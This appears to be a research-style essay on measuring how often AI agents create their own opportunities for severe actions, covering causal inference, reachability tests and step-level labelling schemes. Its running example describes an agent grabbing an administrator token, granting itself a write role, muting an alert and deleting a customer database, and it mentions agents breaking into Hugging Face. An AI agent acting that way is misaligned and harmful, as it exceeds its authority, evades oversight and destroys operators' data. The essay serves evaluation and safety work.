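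The formula also shows where further improvement would help most. Cutting the creation rate by one percentage point lowers the severe-action rate by (1 − g)·u_c points, which is 0.57 for B and about 0.05 for C. Cutting the use rate by one point lowers it by (1 − g)·c points, which is 0.02 for B and 0.475 for C. B's developers should therefore look first at how B still gains access, and C's developers at what C does once it has access. These figures assume that one rate can change without changing the other, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

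### Why runs with access differ from other runs

Model A uses 2% of the opportunities it is given and 20% of those it creates. The runs in which it creates access may have been more dangerous to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that creating access makes the model ten times as likely to misuse it.

Economists encountered this problem in employment data. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under *state dependence*, being unemployed worsens a person's later prospects, so an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would do better. Under *heterogeneity*, people differ from the start in ways the data do not record, and past unemployment is only a sign of who was already at risk.

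He illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for the event. Heterogeneity is like giving people urns with different mixtures and having them put each ball back after drawing it. A run of red balls then suggests that the urn holds many of them, but doesn't change the mixture. State dependence is like giving everyone identical urns and adding red balls to a person's urn whenever they draw one.

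A creation event involves state dependence by definition, because it lets the agent take a severe action that it couldn't take before. It is still uncertain how much of the 20% comes from the act of creation and how much from the kind of run in which creation happens.

Heterogeneity alone could explain the whole difference between A and B. Suppose each model does 1,000 runs that start without an opportunity, and in 20 of them the task is impossible by legitimate means. Each model creates access in all 20 and takes a severe action in 12. In the other 980 runs, A creates access 80 times and takes a severe action in 8 of them, while B never creates access. A has used 20 of its 100 opportunities and B 12 of its 20, which gives the 20% and 60% in the example. B behaves no worse than A on either type of task. Its rate is higher because training stopped it from creating access in the runs where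 access less often led to a severe action.

This may also be a problem outside invented examples, because many of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack had tasks that no model had ever solved.

State dependence could produce the same totals. Training might have made B reluctant to take the first forbidden step but left it with a habit of continuing after taking it. If impossible tasks are the cause, the developers should give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish. If the first step makes the next one easier, it would help to revoke the access as soon as the agent creates it and restart the agent without its earlier reasoning.

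Heckman describes another kind of urn whose contents change at random between draws, regardless of what the person drew. Similarly, an agent may lose track of its operator's prohibitions halfway through a long run, as some did in the experiment by Ying and colleagues. It may then become more likely both to take a password and to misuse it. The password would look like the cause of the misuse, even if the missing prohibitions accounted for most of the effect.

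His own data covered the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before made them more likely to work now, even after he allowed for differences between the women. But estimates that handled those differences poorly greatly overstated the effect, so both explanations can be true. One check he describes is to follow each person for a long time and compare them only with themselves. An evaluator can do something similar by repeating each task many times and comparing runs of the same task. This removes differences between tasks, but two runs of one task can still differ, for instance if the model happens to settle on a reckless plan early in one of them. Separating the explanations properly takes an experiment in which the tester controls which runs get access.

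### Access as both a result and a cause

Comparing models only when they have the same access does not solve the problem, for reasons medical statisticians have long known. Measuring severe actions per opportunity is roughly the same approach.

*Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* uses HIV treatment as an example. Before 2016, doctors began treatment only when a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, fell below a threshold. Treatment then raised the count, which influenced later treatment decisions, and both the count and the treatment affected the patient's health. The epidemiologist James Robins developed methods for data with this kind of feedback. *gfoRmula*, which describes software for one of these methods, says that conventional regression cannot adjust for the feedback properly.

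An agent's access has the same role here as the CD4 count. The agent's actions early in a run change its access, which then limits what it can do next. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why holding such a variable fixed fails, and both apply to the comparison of A and B.

Comparing only runs that contain an opportunity leaves out part of the effect, because B's main improvement is that it creates fewer opportunities.

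It can also introduce *collider bias*, a false association created by selecting cases by a variable with several causes. Both a model's lack of restraint and a task's difficulty can lead to access, so if a restrained model gained access, the task was probably hard. In the example, impossible tasks account for all 20 of B's self-created opportunities but only 20 of A's 100. Even if the evaluator gave both models the same tasks, the runs with access would be an unfair sample for comparing them.

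Robins's approach averages over the values that the intermediate variable takes under each course of treatment, instead of holding it fixed. The four-number formula does this by weighting each model's use rate by the access that the model creates. An evaluator who gives the models the same mix of tasks can compare their severe-action rates directly, without adjustment. Problems arise only when someone divides the runs by whether the agent had access.

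A company may also want to know what A would do if every run started with the access that A now creates in 10% of the runs without a given opportunity. This is harder to answer. In the 1,000 runs above, A took 20 severe actions with its 100 self-created opportunities, but it had no access in the other 900 runs, so what it would have done with access there is unknown. Even if the 100 runs turned out the same way again, the share of runs with a severe action could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. The 2% use rate for given opportunities suggests a low figure, but only if the runs that had a given opportunity resemble those 900. A statistical model can narrow the range by making assumptions about which runs are alike, but the accuracy of its answer depends on those assumptions.

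### What remains of the usual split

Multiplying opportunity by propensity still gives the correct overall rate when a model creates some of its own opportunities. Model A has an opportunity of some kind in 14.5% of its runs and uses one in 13.8% of those, which gives 2.0% overall. The same calculation gives 1.24% for B (6.9% and 18.0%) and 2.48% for C (52.5% and 4.7%). Apart from rounding, these figures describe exactly what happened.

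The propensity is also useful when a security team sees that an agent has just obtained an administrator's token and needs to know how often that model goes on to do something severe. The team should be more worried if the agent is B, which has a use rate of 60%, than if it is C, which has a use rate of 5%.

It is a mistake to treat opportunity and propensity as separate causes, or to reuse one in a setting where the other has changed. Suppose a company has measured an opportunity rate of 14.5% for its current agent, A, and reads in a test report that B uses 18.0% of its opportunities. It multiplies the two, forecasts a severe-action rate of 2.6% for B, and rejects B as more dangerous than A. B's true rate would have been 1.24%. The same method gives 0.7% for C, less than a third of its true rate.

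Forecasts can go wrong even when an agent creates no opportunities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that in open environments, where an agent may meet any number of unfamiliar agents, its propensity shifts with the conditions and old evaluations can become outdated. When an agent creates its own opportunities, retraining it can also make old evaluations outdated, even if the environment has not changed. The usual split between opportunity and propensity remains a reasonable guide where the agent has almost no way to extend its access, because c is then close to zero and the rate is roughly g·u_g.

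Separating the four numbers doesn't make it safe to assume that any of them will hold in another setting. Suppose the company keeps A and removes many of the passwords in its files. This stops 50 of the 80 milder cases in every 1,000 runs without a given opportunity, but the agents with impossible tasks still find ways to get access. The creation rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the company assumes that the use rate is still 20%, it will forecast a severe-action rate of 1.05%. But the remaining 50 opportunities lead to 15 severe actions, so the use rate has risen to 30% and the true severe-action rate is about 1.5%. Removing the passwords was worthwhile, but the company would have to measure both rates again to know how much it had reduced severe actions.

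## Deciding which actions count as creating an opportunity

To measure a creation rate, an evaluator has to decide which steps of a run created an opportunity. In the backup agent's run, it could be step 14, where the agent picked up the administrator token, or step 19, where it gave itself the write role. The following test settles such questions, provided that the evaluator fixes the list, the limit and the level of skill before seeing any runs:

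1. List the severe actions, each as a result that someone can check, such as "the customer database no longer exists".
2. Choose a step limit, k. An opportunity exists if the agent could complete a severe action within k steps.
3. Compare the severe actions within reach after each step with those that would have been within reach if the agent had done nothing. If the step added any, it is a creation event.
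4. Check separately whether the step disabled any oversight that could have stopped a severe action.
5. Judge what is within reach by a fixed level of skill, which is the same for every model.

Let R_k(s) be the set of severe actions that an agent with the fixed level of skill could complete within k steps of situation s. Let s be the situation after the agent's step, and s′ the situation if it had done nothing. The step is a creation event if R_k(s) contains an action that R_k(s′) does not. Because this test compares whole sets, it also counts a step that gives an agent the ability to transfer money when it could already delete a database.

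### Choosing the step limit

At the start of its run, the backup agent was three operations away from deleting the database. It could open the script, use the token to grant itself the write role, and delete the database. It didn't know where the token was, but suppose that one search for text that looks like a token would have found and displayed it. The agent took until step 41 to delete the database only because it was busy with other work.

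| Step limit | Opportunity at the start? | Creation event |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | No | Step 19, when the agent takes the write role |
| k = 2 | No | Step 14, when the agent picks up the token |
| k = 3 or more | Yes | None |

With no limit on the number of steps, everything the agent could ever do is within reach from the start, so it never creates an opportunity. With k = 1, only the last enabling step counts. Ying and colleagues' unsafe set works this way because it contains only actions that the agent can execute immediately. That suits an experiment in which the testers control the opportunity, but a security team that learned of the danger at step 19 would have only one step's warning.

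For this agent, k = 2 is the most useful choice, but no value suits every system. The limit should be long enough to give people some warning, but short enough that an ordinary starting situation doesn't already contain an opportunity. An evaluator can check for such opportunities by applying the test to the starting situations before running any agents. Reporting results for neighbouring values of k also helps, since a ranking of models that holds for only one value is fragile.

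The evaluator has to count each operation as a separate step when applying the limit, because an agent can write a short script that opens a file, grants a role and deletes a database in one tool call. If the evaluator counted calls instead, the deletion would be one step from the start of the run.

### Working out what is within reach

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a version of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They asked whether anyone can tell in advance if a particular right could spread to someone who lacks it. They describe a computer system as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other resource. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the resource. A fixed set of commands changes the table, such as one that lets a file's owner add "read" to another user's cell for that file. A right *leaks* when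 a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it.

They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a right could leak. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A chain of users represents the machine's tape, the rights in the table represent the symbols on the tape, and each command carries out one move. A certain right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it will. If nobody can create new users or files, an algorithm exists, but it may be far too slow to use.

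Despite this result, an evaluator can answer the question for a particular system. A limit of k steps makes this easier because the evaluator only has to consider sequences of up to k operations. The number of sequences grows quickly with k, however. If 50 operations were possible at each step, for example, there would be 2,500 sequences of two operations but more than 15 billion of six.

Security analysts use *attack graphs*, which show how one break-in makes the next possible, to avoid trying every sequence. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik describe each attack technique by the conditions it needs and the conditions it produces. For example, an attacker can copy files to another machine with a program called rcp if the program is available, the attacker has a command line, a network connects the two machines, and the victim's machine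 trusts the attacker's.

The analyst starts with the conditions that already hold. Everything that one technique could add to them forms layer 1, whatever becomes possible next forms layer 2, and so on. In the backup example, having the token is in layer 1, having the write role is in layer 2, and deleting the database is in layer 3.

Ammann and colleagues' method is fast because it assumes that using one technique never makes another impossible. They report that an earlier method took two hours to analyse five machines and eight techniques, and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes. Their method needs at most 229 nodes for the same problem.

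When applied to agents, the method can overstate what is within reach, because agents sometimes lose access, for instance when a token expires. Layer numbers can also understate how many operations an action takes. If a deletion requires a token and a network connection, and getting each takes one operation, the deletion is in layer 2 but takes three operations. An evaluator can therefore rule out everything beyond layer k, then check the remaining severe actions by looking for an actual sequence that is short enough.

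An agent's tools can be described in the same way. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) lists the conditions each tool requires, the conditions it produces, its risk and any authorisation it needs. Evaluators should get this information from the tool's code. *ACaM* (2026), which presents a method for mapping what an agent can do before deployment, gives the example of a weather tool with a leak in its code. The model receives only the tool's description, so it can't detect the leak, and an evaluator who relied on the description couldn't either.

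#### The same skill for every model

The list of techniques also sets the level of skill an evaluator assumes. A perfect attacker would know every undiscovered flaw, so if the evaluator assumed perfect skill, the flaw that agents exploited in OpenAI's package server would have been a given opportunity from the start. If the evaluator instead assumed the skill of the model under test, a more capable model would seem to have more opportunities than a weaker one in the same environment before either had done anything.

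An evaluator could choose techniques by how reliable or easy they are. Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, look for the attack routes most likely to succeed or those that take the attacker the least effort. The evaluator could include only techniques that a reference agent carries out correctly in, say, nine attempts out of ten, and use the same list for every model.

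A more capable model may still create more opportunities. If it uses a previously unknown flaw to get an administrator's password, the test records a creation event, because the reference agent could use the password too. The fixed level of skill applies only to what an agent could do next, so the skill needed to get the password doesn't affect the result.

A model will sometimes complete a severe action that was out of reach according to the list. The evaluator should then add the missing technique and rescore every model's runs. Otherwise, the record will contain a severe action without an opportunity, and the rates will be inconsistent.

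### Comparing with doing nothing

Suppose an engineer gives the backup agent's account the write role while the agent is checking how much disk space is left. The agent can now delete the database, but its check didn't cause this. If we only compared what the agent can do now with what it could do at the start of the run, we would wrongly conclude that the agent created this opportunity.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) dealt with the same problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, when they designed penalties for side effects, the unnecessary changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal. In one of their simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the penalty was based on changes from the starting situation, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

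An *inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In one version, the agent does nothing for the whole run. In the *stepwise* version, it acts as it really did until the most recent step and does nothing only at that step. The stepwise version is better for finding creation events. If the backup agent takes the write role at step 19, a comparison with a wholly inactive agent shows the same difference again at every later step, while the stepwise comparison attributes it to step 19 alone.

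The stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent schedules a job at step 8 that will give it the write role at midnight. The agent doesn't have the role immediately after step 8, and doing nothing at midnight would not have prevented it from getting the role. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with *inaction rollouts*. They take the situations with and without the agent's step, then let each continue while the agent does nothing. The agent gets the role at midnight only in the situation where it scheduled the job, so the evaluator can attribute the role to step 8.

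The paper's measure of side effects, *relative reachability*, is less useful for this purpose than its baseline. It averages the reductions in how easily the agent could reach each possible situation, counting any increase as zero. An agent that picks up an administrator's token can do everything it could do before and more, so its score is zero. The creation test instead counts only gains that bring a severe action within reach.

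### Testing for disabled oversight

The backup agent could already delete the database when it muted the alert at step 23. Muting the alert did not change which severe actions it could take, so the third part of the test would detect nothing. Attack graphs have the same limitation. Ammann and colleagues state that they do not model an attacker getting caught, even though their example network has a system that detects remote logins from outside the firewall but not logins between machines behind it.

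The evaluator therefore needs a second list, also fixed in advance, of the safeguards that could stop a severe action or alert someone in time. Estimating how much each step changes the chance of detection would be difficult, but checking whether a safeguard still works is often easy. The evaluator can copy the environment after the agent's step, delete a dummy database in the copy, and see whether the alert goes off. If it doesn't, but does in a copy where the agent did nothing at that step, the agent disabled it.

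Disabling a safeguard is a creation event if a severe action is within the agent's reach at the time, because the agent then has an opportunity to take that action unobserved. If no severe action is within reach yet, the evaluator should note the disabled safeguard and check again when one is.

Cases where an agent disables oversight should be counted separately from the creation rate. An agent that starts with full administrator rights has a given opportunity in every run, so the creation rate excludes it. Such an agent may be able to make its position more dangerous only by disabling oversight.

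An agent can also leave oversight disabled by failing to act. For example, an engineer might ask it to mute an alert for ten minutes and then turn the alert back on. If the agent forgets, comparing its inaction with a baseline of doing nothing shows no difference. But a rollout from the step where it muted the alert shows that the alert stays off, so the evaluator should date the event to that step and note that the engineer approved muting the alert for only ten minutes.

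### Hard cases

#### Permission requested and granted

Suppose the backup agent had asked an engineer for the write role and the engineer had agreed. The agent would not have had the role without asking, so the opportunity is self-created. The evaluator should date it to the step when the role took effect and mark it as approved. An agent with approved access can still delete the database when disk space runs out.

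When working out what is within the agent's reach, however, the evaluator should assume that nobody will grant any further permissions. Otherwise, an agent that can ask for anything would have every opportunity from the start. Harrison and colleagues similarly recommend deleting from the table any users whom the owner trusts not to pass a right on, before testing whether that right could leak.

An approval means little if the person didn't know what they were approving. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that confirmation requests describe the effect of the action, such as which email will go to whom with which attachment, instead of just asking "continue?". According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of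 those requests may have been harmless, but when people approve nearly everything, an approval is weak evidence that they considered the risk.

#### Access the task needs

Access that a task needs still creates an opportunity if it makes a severe action possible. The evaluator can mark such access as needed, but should decide what the task needs before the run. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) has a language model list the minimum sequence of tool calls it expects a task to require. Such forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that estimates of the authority a task needs can be too narrow or too broad.

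An agent can create an opportunity through ordinary progress on its task. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, some tools became available only after the agent had completed earlier steps. The testers controlled which runs offered a forbidden action, but an agent could make that action available by doing exactly what its operator had asked. Labeling such a step as needed for the task distinguishes it from a step like stealing a token.

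#### A chain of authorised calls

An agent may cause harm through a combination of calls that are each authorised, as Chu points out about attacks on agents. Software that checks permissions one call at a time can't detect this kind of harm.

Suppose an agent may export customer records to a working folder, copy files from there to a website's folder, and publish the website. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but using all three in order publishes the customers' data. With k = 2, this severe action is out of reach at the start and comes within reach when the agent exports the records, so the export is the creation event. With k = 3, the action is within reach from the start, so it is a given opportunity, which the company supplied when it combined those permissions.

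#### Failed and temporary access

An agent that tries an expired password has not created an opportunity, because it can do no more than it could before. Ying and colleagues likewise do not count an attempt as a loss of control if the system safely blocks it. The evaluator should still record the attempt, since it is evidence about the agent's propensity.

Temporary access should count as an opportunity if the agent could have completed a severe action before losing it. For example, a script might grant the agent a role, crash and then remove the role. Similarly, Harrison and colleagues count a right as leaked even if the command that grants it deletes it immediately, because a real program could copy data in the meantime.

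When an agent loses access and later regains it, whether the access counts as new depends on the point of comparison. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, though its main result stands. It also pointed out that a "new" right could mean one that is new since the previous step or new since the start. An evaluator needs both meanings. Suppose an agent starts with a write role, gives it up as instructed and later finds a way to get it back. Regaining the role is a creation event if deletion was impossible just before. But the run doesn't belong in the creation rate, because it started with a given opportunity.

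#### A credential the agent reads but never tries

If an agent opens a file that contains a working token, it has created an opportunity if the token lets it reach a severe action within k steps, because the token is now in its context and it could use the token next. Opening the file counts even if the agent did so for another reason and shows no sign of having noticed the token.

The evaluator can test whether the token works in a copy of the environment. If that is no longer possible, the event should stay marked as uncertain. Counting unnoticed tokens lowers the use rate, because an agent is unlikely to use access it doesn't know it has. The evaluator should therefore label tokens the agent never mentioned or tried, so readers can see the use rate without them.

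### Whether creating an opportunity is itself a violation

Researchers' definitions conflict on whether an agent does wrong by gaining access or only makes a later wrong possible. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count any action beyond the minimum that a user's request requires as privilege escalation. Under this definition, the backup agent's use of the administrator token was a violation if the repair did not require it, whether or not the agent later deleted anything. Li and Zhao also hold that an agent behaves unsafely if it completes its task by exceeding its authority.

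The best argument for this view is that the later harm can depend on luck. The backup agent deleted the database because the disk filled up. In another run, it might take the same token and role but have plenty of disk space, and it would be odd to call taking them acceptable in one run and not the other. An evaluator who waits for the severe action before objecting is also too late to prevent it.

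The definition is hard to apply because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, the minimum set of actions is often unknown in advance. They also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to. That assumption suits a defence against attackers, but no attacker prompted the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

On the other side, Harrison and colleagues stress that leaks are "not necessarily 'bad'", because any useful system lets people pass on some rights. An agent that never gained access during a run could not do many ordinary jobs. Li and Zhao also cite a study in which agents kept to the least privilege necessary in fewer than 15% of requests. Counting all the other requests as violations could make the label almost useless for identifying agents that might delete a database.

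Ying and colleagues' definition of loss of control partly supports this side. It requires an observable effect outside the agent, so merely reading a token does not count. But an agent that gives itself a write role has changed its account's permissions, which would count if its operator had not authorised the change.

The evaluator should record separately whether a step created an opportunity and whether anyone had authorised it. In an invented example, an agent gains dangerous access in 20 of 100 runs that start without an opportunity. It has approval in 12 of those runs and takes a severe action in 3 of the 12. It lacks approval in the other 8 and takes a severe action in 2 of them. The severe-action rate across all 100 runs is therefore 5%. An evaluator who counted only unapproved access as creation would find a creation rate of 8% and a use rate of 25%, which multiply to only 2% because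 they leave out the 3 severe actions that followed approved access. The creation rate should therefore include all 20 cases. A developer deciding whether to release the model can still treat each of the 8 unapproved cases as a failure, including the 6 in which nothing severe followed.

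## Recording the creation of an opportunity as its own event

An evaluator who has worked out which steps created an opportunity needs to record them in a form that other people can count and check. An ordinary log lists the agent's commands and their results, but it doesn't list what the agent could have done next, which is what a creation event changes.

### The fields of the record

The record has one entry for every step that created an opportunity, tried to create one or brought a severe action closer, and one for every severe action. An opportunity that was present from the start gets an entry at step 0, so that the evaluator can calculate its use rate separately. Each entry has eleven fields:

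- *Step*: when the change took effect.
- *Actor*: the agent, person or program that made the change.
- *Kind*: acquiring credentials, widening permissions or disabling oversight.
- *Reach*: the fewest operations in which the reference agent could complete each severe action, without the step and with it.
- *Origin*: given, found or made.
- *Authorised*: whether someone entitled to approve the access had done so.
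- *Needed*: whether the access was on the list of what the task requires, drawn up before the run.
- *Outcome*: attempted or achieved.
- *Enabled*: the severe actions that the step brought within the step limit, or left unwatched.
- *End*: when the access stopped working.
- *Use*: whether anyone used the access for a severe action, and if so when and who.

With a step limit of two operations, the backup agent's entries look like this:

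| Field | Step 14 | Step 19 | Step 23 | Step 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agent | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Kind | Acquiring credentials | Widening permissions | Disabling oversight | None (severe action) |
| Operations to delete the database, without and with the step | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1, then already deleted |
| Origin | Found | Made | Made | – |
| Authorised | No | No | No | No |
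| Needed | No | In part | No | No |
| Outcome | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved |
| Enabled | Deleting the database | Nothing new | Deleting it with no alert | – |
| End | Still open after the run | Still open after the run | Alert still off after the run | – |
| Use | Step 41, same agent | Step 41, same agent | Step 41, same agent | – |

Only step 14 counts towards the creation rate. Step 23 is also a creation event, but the evaluator counts disabled oversight separately. Step 19 gets an entry because it brought the deletion from two operations away to one. Recording the distance instead of a yes or no lets a reader who prefers a limit of one operation find the creation event at step 19 without relabelling the run.

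The *authorised* field refers to the access, not to the command that produced it. The agent was entitled to read the old script at step 14, but nobody had given it an administrator's rights. Step 19 is marked "in part" on the assumption that the evaluator's list allowed the repair to change the backup settings, while the role the agent took also covered the customer database.

Each entry should also point to saved copies of the environment and the agent's context at that step, because rerunning the agent from there requires both.

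### What published schemes would record

In 2026 several research groups labelled agent runs step by step, mostly to train guardrails, which are programs that check each action an agent proposes and can block it. They wanted to know when a guardrail should intervene, so they labelled risks and violations rather than changes in what the agent could reach. Applying their labelling rules to the backup agent can still show how much of its route to the database the labels would record.

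*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) comes closest to recording the creation of an opportunity. It marks three steps in each unsafe run: the *signal*, the first action that reveals preparation for the violation; the *boundary*, the first action that is itself unsafe; and the *last preventable step*, the last point at which the harm can still be stopped. For the backup agent, these would be roughly steps 14, 19 and 41. Step 14 is doubtful because labellers are instructed to be cautious about early signals, and they might see nothing unusual in opening a script. The signal and the boundary would then both fall on step 19.

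A run has only one mark of each type, so the muted alert at step 23 gets none. The labels also stop once the harm has occurred, so they would miss much of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where agents kept gaining access after the first harmful command. A failed attempt at something irreversible gets the same mark as a successful one, but an evaluator counting opportunities needs to distinguish them.

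In *MOBILEGRAIL*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) call an action unsafe only if the action itself produces the forbidden effect. In their example, a phone agent picks the wrong recipient for a payment, enters the amount and taps "Send", which opens a confirmation box. All three actions count as safe, and only tapping "Confirm" is unsafe. A separate *intervention window*, during which a guardrail may already block the agent, opens at the first action that the user's request can't explain.

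Under these rules, step 41 is unsafe. Steps 19 and 23 are probably unsafe in their own right, because Zhang and colleagues count making a file public without permission as a violation even before anyone receives the link. Step 14 would be safe and outside the window, since an agent investigating a failed backup has a good reason to open an old script. If an engineer had approved the write role, step 19 would also be safe, although the agent could delete the database just as easily. A scheme that labels only violations therefore doesn't record any opportunity that an agent creates with permission.

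*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) labels a run's *prefix*, which is everything up to a chosen decision point. A prefix is safe if the task can proceed without harm, unsafe if there is already enough evidence that harm will follow, and potentially unsafe if there is a real risk but no explicit harmful intent. The backup agent's prefixes would probably change from safe to potentially unsafe at step 14 or 19. That change would show roughly when the risk grew, but not what caused it.

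A more basic problem is that these labels don't separate creating an opportunity from using it. They predict what the agent will do, so they combine what it can reach with how it tends to behave. A cautious agent with an administrator's token could receive the same label as a reckless agent without one.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) labels each step of a phone agent's run as harmful or safe. An action is harmful if it would violate the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome, and the paper's examples include permission escalation and silently altering settings. Steps 19, 23 and 41 would therefore probably all be labelled harmful, but the labels wouldn't show which step made the deletion possible and which carried it out.

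The table summarises how the published rules would apply to the invented run.

| Scheme | Labelled data | Step 14 | Step 19 | Step 23 | Step 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 22,000 steps in 3,184 training runs | Signal, or no mark | Boundary | No mark of its own | Last preventable step |
| Xiong and colleagues | 75,180 prefixes | Safe or potentially unsafe | Potentially unsafe | Potentially unsafe | Unsafe |
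| Feng and colleagues | Benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks | Probably safe | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Zhang and colleagues | 21,605 steps in 2,239 training runs | Safe | Probably unsafe | Probably unsafe | Unsafe |

### Labels that depend on the ending

If the disk has plenty of space in a second run and the backup agent deletes nothing, that run still contains the same creation event as the first. The record should show the event in both runs.

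Several labelling schemes might not record the token. In Gu and colleagues' scheme, a language model proposes labels after reading the complete run and the verdict an existing benchmark gave it. Runs judged safe get no labels, so the token would go unrecorded if the benchmark had classified the second run as safe.

For *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected runs of command-line agents on 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks. They went further by labelling every step of the benign tasks as benign. The backup agent was doing an honest repair for an engineer, so under this rule even deleting the database would count as benign.

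They also tested whether a detector could anticipate harm one step ahead, and report accuracy of up to 96.77%. As they describe the test set, it consists of the steps immediately before harmful ones. A detector that flagged every step would therefore score 100%. The test can't show how often similar steps lead to nothing, which is what an evaluator needs to know about creation events. (Luo and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.)

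In an invented example, an agent starts 1,000 runs without an opportunity, creates one in 100 of them, and takes a severe action in 20 of those 100. Its creation rate is 10% and its use rate is 20%. An evaluator who looks for creation events only in the runs with a severe action will find 20, for a creation rate of 2% and a use rate of 100%. Both pairs multiply to a severe-action rate of 2%, so the evaluator can't detect the mistake from that rate, but should suspect it when the use rate is close to 100%.

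Knowing that a task is risky can also lead people to label steps too early. Zhang and colleagues examined three runs from MobileRisk, a benchmark that marks where a risk begins. One run is marked at a one-second wait at step 2, although the agent didn't ask for the risky change of location until step 11. Another is marked at a tap at step 7 that only displayed more items, although the agent didn't confirm their removal until step 28. Zhang and colleagues accept that such labels can be reasonable under MobileRisk's definition. But they would be wrong as a record of when an opportunity was created, because waiting for a second doesn't extend what an agent can do.

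#### Hiding the ending

Feng and colleagues forbid their annotators to use later screens, later actions or the outcome when labeling a step. An evaluator should follow the same rule when recording creation events. But these annotators also work without the earlier steps, and an evaluator needs those to tell whether an agent was given a token or found it.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that knowing what happened earlier in a run helps in judging an action. They tested guardrails on 35 pairs of runs in which the agent took the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without. A guardrail that kept a running note of what the user had authorised judged both runs correctly in 22 pairs. Without the part of the note that covered authorisation, it did so in 7. Annotators should therefore see everything up to and including the step they are labelling, and nothing after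 it.

Gu and colleagues use part of this remedy. A second model checks each proposed label and sees only the run so far, without the benchmark result or the first model's reasoning. It can reject a label that makes sense only in hindsight, but it is less useful for finding creation events in runs the first model left unmarked.

An evaluator can measure the effect of hindsight directly by having two groups label the same sample of runs, with only one group seeing the endings. If that group finds many more creation events than the other group does in runs that ended badly, but not in the rest, the ending is affecting its judgement. Matched runs provide another check. Gu and colleagues generated 512 unsafe runs, each paired with a harmless run that is identical until the unsafe act. Annotators who don't know how a run ends should label the shared steps the same way in both.

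#### Agreement between annotators

Having two people label the same steps separately shows whether the rules are clear enough to follow. Because creation events are rare, the share of steps on which the two agree is a poor measure. In an invented example, each annotator marks 10 of 1,000 steps as creation events, but only 4 of those steps are marked by both. They still agree on 98.8% of the steps, mostly because both left nearly everything unmarked.

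A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here p_e is 98.0% and κ is about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reporting the plain counts also helps. Both annotators marked only 4 of the 16 steps that at least one of them marked.

The 2026 schemes provide little evidence of this kind. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to produce all their labels and reported no measure of agreement. Feng and colleagues had people label their benchmark and used a written manual to settle disagreements. They describe an automated judge's agreement with the final labels as high. Zhang and colleagues used the apps' stored data to identify which action caused a violation, and had human annotators verify their benchmark.

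Gu and colleagues instead compared, for each of 14 guardrails, the share of unsafe runs it flagged at any point with the share it flagged by the last preventable step. The two measures rank the guardrails almost identically (a correlation of 0.991), and for 12 of them the shares differ by at most 2.3 percentage points. This is some reassurance that the labeller did not place the last preventable step too early, since many good catches would then have counted as late. The comparison would not reveal marks placed too late, and it does not test the signal, which is the mark closest to a creation event.

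### Other ways the record can go wrong

#### Counting every token

If an agent opens a file of ten administrator tokens that all let it delete the same database, it has created one opportunity, not ten. Suppose this happens in 100 runs and the agent deletes the database in 20 of them. The use rate is then 20%. Counting each token as an opportunity would give 1,000 opportunities and a use rate of 2%, which would make the agent look more restrained than it was.

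When ten tokens give an agent access to the same severe action, only the first brings that action within reach, so there is one creation event. The count can be checked against the list of severe actions. Leaving aside disabled oversight, a run can't contain more creation events than there are actions on the list, unless the agent lost access and regained it. The entry should still list all ten tokens, because revoking one doesn't end the access if the others still work.

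#### Relying on the agent's explanation

Feng and colleagues' automated judge for misuse tasks relies partly on the agent's own reasoning. It is instructed to focus on the intent expressed there, allow neutral steps and answer "no" when the evidence is unclear. If the backup agent wrote at step 14 that it was checking how the old script connected to the server, such a judge would not flag the step. Even if the explanation were true, the agent would still have the token.

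An agent's reasoning is useful evidence of why it took a step, but to establish what it could do afterwards, the evaluator should compare the permissions in the environment before and after each step. The apps Zhang and colleagues built make this kind of comparison after every action. Comparing permissions is more reliable than reading the commands because similar commands can have different effects. In the Dropbox app, for instance, they found that tapping "Delete link" only opened a confirmation box, while tapping "Share" shared the file immediately.

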